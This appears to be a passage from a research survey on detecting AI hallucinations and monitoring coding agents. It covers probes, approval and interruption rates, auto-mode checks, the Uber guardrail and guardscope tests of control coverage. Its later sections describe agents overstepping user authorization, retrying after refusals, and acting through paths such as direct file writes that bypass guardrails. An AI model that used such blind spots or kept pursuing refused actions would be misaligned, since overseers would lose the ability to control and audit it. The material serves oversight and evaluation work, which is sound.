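The linear probe's advantage is clearest in long text. On the smaller Llama model, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next word beat the probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics.

In Farquhar and colleagues' earlier experiments, semantic entropy beat an activation-based classifier, which averaged only 0.69. They trained it on 400 examples per question set, each with one label for the whole answer. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 samples and labelled individual words in the long samples. These differences probably explain much of the improvement.

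The labels are imperfect. A human who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 729 (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same system labelled the long answers used for testing, so some of the probes' outputs may have been scored as wrong when they were right, or as right when they matched a labelling error.

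LoRA adapters can also change what the model writes. When training included no penalty for departing from the original model, a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 53% and lowered the AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

### From a good AUC to a usable alarm

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but an operator still has to choose a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering it catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The AUC also doesn't reflect how common errors are, and precision falls when they are rare, as it does for guardrail alarms. At the threshold where the LoRA probe catches 72% of false entities and flags 10% of true ones, its precision would be 64% if one entity in five were false, but only 7% if one in 100 were.

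False alarms also become more likely as a reply gets longer. If a reply contains 30 correct names and dates and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. A system that stopped at the first alarm would interrupt nearly every accurate answer of that length.

The best threshold can even change during a single answer. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) probed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they reasoned step by step. The probes detected wrong steps with overall AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93. On the Llama model, the probe ranked steps better in the first third of the reasoning (AUC about 0.89) than in the last third (0.82). But most early errors scored below the fixed threshold of 0.5, so the probe caught only about a third of them, compared with more than 80% of the late ones. A lower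 threshold at the start would catch more early errors, and stopping at those errors would avoid the most wasted work.

### How many words get out first

For a reply that appears as the model writes it, the delay before an alarm is crucial. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, borrows a method from factory quality control called CUSUM. It keeps a running total of evidence:

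new total = max(0, old total + ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀))

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the latest token's measurements if the text has become false, and *p*₀ is their probability if the text is still faithful. Evidence of an error raises the total and evidence of faithful text lowers it, but never below zero. An alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold.

Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 answers that models had written from source documents, a task closer to grounding than the one Obeso and colleagues studied. He calculates that each token of false text supplies about 3.5 units of evidence on average. Keeping false alarms to one per 100 faithful tokens requires about ln 100, or 4.6 units, so the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. The best practical detector, a small neural network that reads the measurements in order, caught fewer than a third of the errors and took 11 to 13 tokens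 to detect those. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens when missed errors were included.

False passages in these answers averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm would arrive around the end of the false passage or after it. The threshold also allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, which means more than one in a typical clean answer, since the answers averaged about 120 tokens. To interrupt only 1% of clean answers, the false alarm rate would have to be about 120 times lower, and the detector would then catch even fewer errors.

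*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a much shorter delay of 1.2 tokens and an average saving of 18 tokens when generation stops at that point. Its detector flagged hallucinated tokens with 72% precision and 68% recall. The delay cannot be compared with Itkin's without a matching false-alarm rate on faithful text. An operator could also hold back the last sentence or two until the detector has scored them, but this would help only with errors that the detector eventually catches.

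### New subjects, new models and agents

Obeso and colleagues' probes did well on medical questions they had not been trained on, but their training questions had also covered medicine. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran a harder test by training classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in one of six fields, including law, finance, science and computer code, and then applying them to the others. Across five small models, the average AUC fell from 0.78 within a field to 0.56 in a new one. The tasks also differed between fields, from answering trivia to judging the tone of financial news, so the change of subject may not account for the whole drop.

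*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements worked well on one another's data but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. But operators can't anticipate every kind of error, so they still need to test a probe on cases from their own deployment.

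A new model normally needs a new probe because its activations differ from the old model's, but the labelled text may be reusable. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral on Llama's answers, and its AUC stayed within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. There is less evidence on the largest models, since most of the 2026 experiments described here, including those by Lu and colleagues and by Vaddi and Vaddi, used models with 3 to 20 billion parameters.

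An agent's false statement may be a tool call with the wrong amount or account. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained a small classifier on activations at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. They used 2,411 tool calls per model, mostly calculations. The classifier was 73% to 86% accurate, depending on the model. Asking the model three times and comparing the calls was about 94% accurate, with almost no false alarms, but it missed 21% to 56% of the wrong calls and took several times as much computation.

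The classifier, at 73% accuracy for Llama and 74% for Qwen, may have been less accurate than a system that accepted every call. The results for repeated sampling imply that about a quarter of Llama's calls and a tenth of Qwen's were wrong. If the classifier faced the same mix, accepting every call would have been about 76% accurate for Llama and 89% for Qwen.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested uncertainty measures on five models working through multi-step tasks with tools. Comparing repeated attempts at the whole task was often the most reliable method, and asking the model to assess its own attempt was usually the best of the methods that needed little computation. Each repeated attempt repeats the tool calls, so a live refund agent would need simulated tools to avoid paying the customer several times. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026)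 adds that errors in successive steps are correlated, so accurate confidence scores for single steps give limited information about the whole task, and a score at the last step comes too late to prevent errors.

### Stop, hedge, look it up or escalate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop answering. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, by replacing the answer with an abstention such as "I don't know" whenever a probe scored any token above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from 212 to 96. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the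 method is not reliable enough for production.

A system can also let the model qualify or correct the doubtful statement. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-12B at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. After training, and with the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen each time, hallucinations fell by 58%, by the company's own measurements. Of that reduction, 13 percentage points came from resolving the flagged claims, 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate, and 10 from the model hallucinating less after training. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 30%.

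Looking up a doubtful claim takes time, but a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary search, so an operator could set a lower threshold for searching than for stopping. A search can also fail. For example, Obeso and colleagues' labelling system missed some planted errors. For tool calls, Healy and colleagues suggest blocking the call, asking the user to confirm it, switching to another tool or having the model try again. Escalation to a human suits claims that a search cannot settle, provided that alarms are rare enough for staff to read them.

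A system can detect errors well and still respond to them poorly. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which compares 14 measures of uncertainty in agents, finds that the step containing the error is not always the step where intervening helps most. To know whether an intervention helps, an operator would therefore have to compare final outcomes with and without it.

### Confident errors and closed models

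If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a repeated correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such consistent errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these errors become more common when a raw language model is trained to be an assistant. They asked 22,267 factual questions of five models before and after this training. Wrong answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as frequent. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. When the researchers sampled again, 68% of these confident errors recurred with the same false name.

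Huang and colleagues also report that the AUC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before the training to 0.51 after it. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured on models that had already had such training. Huang and colleagues specifically resampled confident errors and used a setting that produces less varied answers, so their figure may not apply to ordinary traffic. Models also make confident errors on questions for which they have the correct knowledge, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents.

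Probes don't depend on disagreement, so they may catch some of these errors. Obeso and colleagues' trivia test used only questions that a model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, and the LoRA probe reached 0.98 on the larger Llama model. But the five wrong answers could have differed from one another. A misconception common enough for a web search to support would also be labelled true in the training data. Because these probes mainly detect invented details, they can also miss a false connection between real things. One model output in the study described lithium as "generally considered compatible with breastfeeding", which overstates its safety without inventing a name or number.

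Customers who use a closed model through its supplier's interface receive text and sometimes word probabilities, but no activations, so only the supplier can run a probe inside the model. Customers can still sample the model repeatedly. They can also ask it whether a sentence it wrote is a hallucination, but in Obeso and colleagues' tests this gave AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Or they can have an open model read the finished text and probe that model's activations, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) does. Obeso and colleagues typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when a probe in one model read another model's text. Their probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the facts to recognize a true statement. This could be a problem for customers of closed models, who often use the largest models available.

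## Anthropic's usage data on coding agents: approvals, interruptions and blocked actions

An operator who cannot see inside a closed model can still record every time the agent stops. A user may refuse an action or interrupt the work, a guardrail may block a tool call, or the agent may pause to ask a question. Anthropic has published figures on all of these from millions of interactions with agents that run on its Claude models, but each kind of stop depends on the user and the product as well as on the agent's behavior.

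### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions, so it assessed each one from the instructions and conversation that accompanied it. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions.

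For privacy reasons, Claude did the classifying and staff did not read the conversations. The appendix to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the company's tool for such studies. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each. The tool groups similar answers, Claude describes each group, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic warns in the appendix that if a question asks for a problem and doesn't allow the answer "none", Claude will find a problem in every conversation. The autonomy study did allow answers such as "not inferable".

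About 80% of the API tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none, such as when an agent was moderating a user's message. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on the human involvement visible in the data, though customers may review some work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Anthropic also could not distinguish real actions from tests.

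Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many sessions. In other research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that a typical session has about four turns, with around 10 actions per turn. A turn is a user's prompt and the work that follows. If 0.8% of the actions in such sessions were irreversible and spread randomly, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share is likely to be lower, but the published figure is not enough to work out how much lower.

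### More automatic approval and more interruptions

During the study, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users could switch to full automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

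Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This would explain both trends, since someone who approves every action can reject one before it runs and has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also set longer tasks. If a newcomer's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 18, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns respectively works out to one interruption per 200 actions for both. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could account for some of the increase.

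The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users might have preferred automatic approval even in their first week. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits changed with experience or already differed between users.

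Independent evidence only partly supports the idea that watching replaces approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards. Only 20% of the sample logged or audited agent actions. Because these are self-reports from volunteers, they are better evidence of how the habits are related than of how common they are.

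The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of agent errors. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, and in the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements, so counting every interruption as a failure would penalize the agent even when it had already helped enough.

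In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they interrupted because the agent misunderstood the task, 51% because it made changes beyond the request, and 34% because of risky commands. These are percentages of developers who recognized a reason, however rarely it arose, while Anthropic's are percentages of interruptions, so the two do not conflict. The difference matters to operators because a rare interruption over a risky command deserves more attention than frequent ones over speed.

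### When the agent stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also leave more details unspecified and have more steps, so an agent that asked at a fixed rate per step would show a similar rise. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, can also add questions.

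Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and seek confirmation before acting (11%). A rise in requests for confirmation could mean that the agent had become more cautious or that users were setting riskier tasks.

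Reviewers could check whether the agent asks at the right moments by marking, in a random sample of tasks, the points where a competent assistant would have needed an answer. The agent's sensitivity is the share of those points at which it asked, and its precision is the share of its questions that were necessary. Counting questions alone measures neither, and would make an agent that asks about everything look the most careful.

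In the API sample, human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who delegate more. It cannot test the second explanation because the API data do not show how experienced a user is.

### How much an approval proves

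Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had put the figure at 93% in an earlier engineering account. Anthropic argues that so high a rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex, but the rate alone cannot establish this. If 97% of requests are acceptable, a user who reads them carefully will approve 97%, and so will one who rejects 3% at random. Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents, but a plan leaves room to disagree about approach in a way that a routine command does not.

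Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results allow a rough estimate of how well an approval indicates that an action is safe. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and users approve 97% of all requests and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 8.6 of the 9,700 approved actions are then dangerous. The share of dangerous actions falls only from 0.10% to 0.089%, so an approval gives the operator almost no information about whether an action is safe. Real users may catch more dangerous actions than the testers, who had none of their own code at stake.

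The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands it missed, compared with about 16 expected if their errors were independent of the check's. Adding human approval after the check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Practitioners' accounts suggest that their attention varies by action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time, but 77% paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Approval of a deletion may therefore be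 better evidence of review than approval of a file read, a difference that an overall approval rate doesn't show. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

Careful code review is not evidence that a developer also reviews approval prompts carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could explain. Code review also would not reveal that an agent had read a file of passwords, because doing so leaves no trace in the finished code.

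Anthropic acted on its findings by making auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The interruption and approval rates in the autonomy study were therefore measured under an older default. A person who sees a prompt only after several blocked actions may respond differently from one who has already approved 50 prompts that day.

### What the automatic check blocks and misses

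The check's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, of which it missed 9, so the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an unauthorized place. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests.

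In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" asks the agent to tidy a proposed code change but doesn't say that it may overwrite the project's history. Blocks can also depend on what the user authorized, so the same command may be acceptable in one session and a violation in the next. Interpreting a block therefore requires the user's request as well as the command.

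Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the systems may have flagged the two modes at different rates. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, for example, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be slightly higher in auto mode, since 3 × 2.4% is 7.2%. The planted-command experiment avoids these problems because the testers and the check judged identical commands.

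### What the agent does after a refusal

A check may block a safe action, but what the agent does next still shows how it responds to limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most actions run inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. A second agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

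Refusals make up 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of reviewed ones. If engineers enlarged the sandbox, fewer harmless actions would reach the reviewer, and the refusal rate among reviewed actions would rise even if the agent stayed the same. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings.

Whether an agent takes a safer route or asks the user after a refusal depends partly on its instructions. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* tells the agent to continue only with a materially safer alternative and otherwise to ask the user. An agent that keeps pursuing the refused result is therefore breaking an explicit rule, which is more informative than the original overreach.

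Deciding what counts as a repeat takes judgement. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing refusal of a single action from refusal of a whole approach. If a user rejects a command that deletes a folder, they may object to deleting it at all, or only to deleting it without a backup. An agent that makes a backup and asks again respects the second objection but not the first. The log should therefore record the reason for the refusal, and a reviewer should decide whether the next attempt had the same forbidden result.

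Limits on repeated attempts also affect the count. Codex ends a turn after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, and Claude Code has similar limits. A very persistent agent and a moderately persistent one may therefore both be stopped after three refusals. The share of first refusals that lead to a repeat is less sensitive to this cut-off than the average number of repeats. Sessions that hit the limit are worth counting separately.

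### A falling block rate and a worse agent

In an invented example, a company replaces the model in its coding agent at the start of May. Its log shows 200 tasks in April and 200 in May, of the same kinds and from the same users, and the check does not change. Reading a file never triggers a block. Reviewers examine every blocked command and agree that it exceeded what the user had authorized.

| Invented log | April, old model | May, new model |
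|---|---|---|
| File reads | 3,000 | 10,800 |
| Commands | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Blocked commands | 40 | 60 |
| – first attempts | 36 | 40 |
| – repeats after a refusal | 4 | 20 |
| Blocks per 100 actions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Blocks per 100 commands | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Blocks per 100 tasks | 20 | 30 |
| First refusals followed by a repeat | 11% | 50% |

Blocks per action halved because the new model reads many more files, but blocks per task rose by half. A manager who tracked only blocks per action might give the agent more freedom. Repeated attempts accounted for 16 of the 20 additional blocks. The new model initially oversteps about as often as the old one (the change from 36 to 40 could easily be chance), but it tries again after half of those blocks, compared with one in nine for the old model.

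The company could reach this result from the log in four steps. It would first count blocks per action and per task, because the two can move in opposite directions when the agent takes more steps. It would then calculate the rates separately for each tool and task type, so that thousands of harmless reads don't dilute the rate for commands. Next, it would link each refusal to the agent's following steps and count first attempts separately from repeats. Finally, it would compare model versions on the same tasks.

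It also has to separate new users from experienced ones. Suppose newcomers use automatic approval in 20% of their sessions and experienced users in 40%, and each group accounts for half of all sessions. The overall rate is 30%. If the number of sessions then doubles and all the additional ones come from newcomers, the rate falls to 25% although no one has changed their habits. This can happen in practice, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

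Even a careful breakdown leaves more than one possible explanation. The company in the example might have shortened its refusal message in May, and the new model might have retried because the message no longer gave a reason. Running both models on the same tasks with each message would show whether the model or the message caused the repeats. If the new model repeats more often than the old one with both messages, the company has good grounds to restrict it or return to the old model.

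### Questions that need outside access

Anthropic sells the product it measured, and its findings supported a change that lets the product work with fewer interruptions. The two surveys come from universities, but they rely on what developers remember and report, so they cannot verify Anthropic's rates. An outside team would need the underlying sessions to check whether Claude correctly labelled its own interruptions and errors.

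Anthropic has given outside researchers limited access to its data in a pilot that it describes as probably the first of its kind. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own research questions. METR's sample held about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. The groups could publish unwelcome findings, but Claude answered their questions, Anthropic ran the analysis, and no outsider saw the conversations. Anthropic also edited or removed 1.8% of METR's clusters, covering about 3% of the conversations, and said it withheld only details of how users had evaded safeguards. The conversations came from individual subscribers who had agreed to share data, so the sample cannot represent companies that run agents on important systems.

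To learn whether auto mode causes fewer harmful actions than manual approval, Anthropic would have to run an experiment on real work, with the mode assigned at random and the results judged by people who do not know the assignment. Its current data also cannot show what would have happened after most interruptions if the user had let the agent continue.

Anthropic nevertheless argues from the autonomy study that rules requiring a human to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The planted-command experiment supports the first claim for programmers. But software is unusually easy to test before release, and Anthropic acknowledges that the move from approval to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise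 as producing it.

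## Checking an agent's actions before they run: four studies from 2026

Counts of approved and blocked actions include only the actions that reached a user or a check, and a check can use only the information it receives. Engineers at Uber built a guardrail that compares each request and reply with a description of the agent's job. Another team measured which actions never reach such controls. The other two papers concern runtime verification, which means checking a running program against a formal rule. They test rules that depend on earlier steps, such as whether anyone approved a deletion.

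### A boundary for each agent

A ride-booking assistant shouldn't give medical advice, even to a user who asks in good faith, but a guardrail that checks only for attacks may allow it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's attempt to stop both attacks and off-topic requests. Each agent has four lists written in ordinary language: requests it should accept, requests it should refuse, replies it may give, and replies it may not. A language model drafts the list of accepted requests from the agent's code, prompts, tools and product requirements, and the team adds legitimate requests from live traffic.

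A second model, the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the lists with each incoming message and outputs a single token, allow or block. It checks the agent's final reply in the same way, and both checks are synchronous.

To test the design, Pal and colleagues wrote a benchmark of messages to and from four imaginary agents, which handle office work, Slack channels, banking and travel. The results below come from 2,000 messages, about half of which the guardrail should block.

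| What the checking model received | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Blocked list only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowed list, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Allowed and blocked lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocked list alone does badly on off-topic messages because nobody can list everything outside an agent's purpose. Pal and colleagues prefer the allowed list alone, which has the highest overall accuracy (95.9%). Adding the blocked list to it cut wrongly approved messages from 47 to 20 but raised wrongly blocked ones from 36 to 82. For an agent that moves money, fewer wrong approvals could well be worth the extra needless refusals.

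The benchmark's labels follow the same allowed lists that the guardrail reads. The scores therefore measure how well the model applies a list, and a mistake in the list would not lower them. Pal and colleagues report that, on live traffic, the guardrail blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and allows under 2% of bad ones, but they give no sample sizes.

The guardrail also does not inspect the tool calls between the request and the reply. The shop's agent from the first section could refund $480 for a $48 kettle and pass both checks, because the request and the reply would both be about a refund. Pal and colleagues plan to add checks on tool calls.

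### Speed under load

Uber wants at least 90% of calls to the checking model to finish within 100 milliseconds. Calls are faster because the model answers with one token and because about 93% of its input consists of fixed instructions and lists, which the system can process once and reuse.

Pal and colleagues tested the model on a single accelerator (a specialized processor) at 5 to 50 requests a second. The 90th percentile, the time within which 90% of calls finished, stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. At that load, about one call in 100 takes more than 100 milliseconds. A conversation with ten requests and ten replies needs 20 calls, so if slow calls are independent, about 18% of such conversations would contain at least one. These times exclude delays in the network and the rest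 of the application.

The system rejects any input above 4,096 tokens before the model reads it, to keep calls short. This affected 2.1% of a sample of production traffic. Pal and colleagues do not explain whether the agent then refuses the message or handles it unchecked. An operator should count these cases separately, because refusals could outnumber the guardrail's other mistaken blocks and unchecked messages would be a gap in coverage.

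### Shadow mode and what it can measure

Uber's guardrail records six fields for every interaction: the decision, the agent, the boundary checked, the policy version, the delay and the final outcome. Routine records omit message text. Uber keeps a limited sample of the text, with sensitive details reduced or removed, and deletes it after a set period. This protects privacy, but reviewers cannot tell a bad request from a false alarm using the six fields alone.

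Uber first runs a new policy in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and staff compare its verdicts with the active policy's. If the new policy does well, Uber enforces it on a limited scale before making it the active one. A person must approve every activation, and the old policy remains available if something goes wrong.

Pal and colleagues warn that block rates and disagreements between policies are not error rates. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, the active policy blocks 200 and a new one blocks 260. The new policy blocks 80 requests that the active one allows, and allows 20 that the active one blocks. The new policy is right in all 100 disagreements if the 80 are violations and the 20 are legitimate, and wrong in all 100 if the reverse is true. The counts are the same in both cases. They also leave out any bad request that both policies allow.

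To estimate errors, Uber uses a stronger model to judge each sampled interaction without giving it the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then settle the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Uber also tests each revised list on examples that staff did not use to write it. DoorDash's published procedure for calibrating judges does not include this step.

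### Which actions reach a check

An agent running on a computer can act without making a tool call that passes through a guardrail. Its program may write a file directly, open its own network connection or leave a process running in the background. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and compares seven places to put a control, plus a setup with no control. An action counts as checked if it passes through the control, as prevented if something else stops it, such as a block on outside connections, and as bypassed if it takes effect without passing through the control.

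Their software first predicts a control's coverage from its source code. It then replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent program, with no language model involved, so every run is the same. A sensor records what actually happened from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs open files and use the network. The software compares this record with the control's own log.

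Before each measurement, the software attempts an action that the policy forbids. Measurement begins only after the control has blocked the action and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would appear to have a gap in its coverage.

Toyoda and colleagues ran the tests mainly with the agent program Pi. They repeated one design with OpenClaw, another agent program, and got the same counts. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. The table shows four of the positions.

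| Position of the control | Paths always checked, by analysis (of 15) | Result for the 15 test actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web-based tools | 1 | Checked only the web-based tool calls |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other outside connections blocked | 3 | Checked the 7 tool calls; the network block stopped 2 other actions |
| The agent program's own permission system | 5 | Checked the 7 tool calls; 8 other actions bypassed it |
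| Kernel | 13 | ActPlane checked 7 actions; 8 bypassed it, including all 7 tool calls |

The figure of 13 is an upper limit for a control in the kernel. Each product checks only the events its developers chose to intercept, and ActPlane did not intercept the tool calls or one type of network message. The permission system and ActPlane each checked about half of the actions in the test, with little overlap. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. Adding a gateway to the permission system supplied more detail about tool calls but left the same eight actions unchecked.

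A control that monitors more activity also receives less context about each action. A kernel control receives the name of a file and the program that opened it, but not the tool call or user request that led to the access. It also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage analysis remains untested. Toyoda and colleagues also stress that "checked" means only that an action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

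### When an empty log means that nothing was checked

If the permission system were the only control, its log would contain no decisions about eight of the 15 test actions. The log could show no blocked file changes even if the agent had changed a thousand files by a path that bypassed the check, and an operator reading it might wrongly conclude that the agent had attempted no improper changes.

A falling number of trigger events can mislead in the same way. In an invented example, an agent attempts 20 forbidden changes a week through tool calls, and the guardrail blocks 18. After an update, the agent still attempts 20 but makes half of them by writing files directly, which the guardrail doesn't check. The guardrail now blocks 9 of the 10 it receives. Blocks have halved, but the number of forbidden changes that take effect has risen from 2 to 11. The guardrail still catches 90% of the changes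 it receives, but only 45% of the total.

To notice this, the operator needs a count of actions from a source other than the guardrail, such as the operating system or the service that the agent changes. If that count holds steady while the guardrail's count of checked actions drops, the agent has probably found a path that the guardrail doesn't check. Repeating guardscope's opening test at intervals, with an action that the policy must refuse, would also show whether the guardrail still works on the paths it is supposed to cover.

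### A rule about one call and a rule about a sequence

Even a check that receives every action may lack the history needed to judge it. A rule about a single call can forbid all deletions or allow them all. "No deletion without a current approval" requires the check to know what happened earlier. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. If "current" means no more than 24 hours old, the rule is:

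□ ∀x ( delete(x) → ◆[0, 24 h] approved(x) )

The square means "always", ∀x means "for every item x", and the diamond with its time range means "at some point in the last 24 hours". The formula means that whenever the agent deletes an item, someone must have approved its deletion within the previous 24 hours. The following trace is invented.

| Step | Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | Agent lists folders A and B | Allow; the rule does not apply |
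| 2 | Monday 09:10 | Manager approves deleting A | Record the approval |
| 3 | Monday 09:15 | Agent tries to delete A | Allow; the approval is 5 minutes old |
| 4 | Monday 09:20 | Agent tries to delete B | Block; nobody has approved it |
| 5 | Monday 10:00 | Manager approves deleting B | Record the approval |
| 6 | Tuesday 11:00 | Agent tries to delete B | Block; the approval is 25 hours old |

The attempts at steps 4 and 6 are the same call with the same argument, but the rule blocks them for different reasons. It would have allowed the deletion of B at 09:00 on Tuesday. The rule has a loophole, because one approval covers any number of deletions of the same item within 24 hours, so an operator who wants a fresh approval each time must add that condition. The rule also doesn't check whether an approval was justified, although Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted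 among their prompts.

Programmers can enforce the same rule with ordinary code that records approvals. Writing it as a formula keeps the rule in one place, where an auditor can read it, and lets a general-purpose monitor apply it to different agents.

### An offline test on recorded attacks

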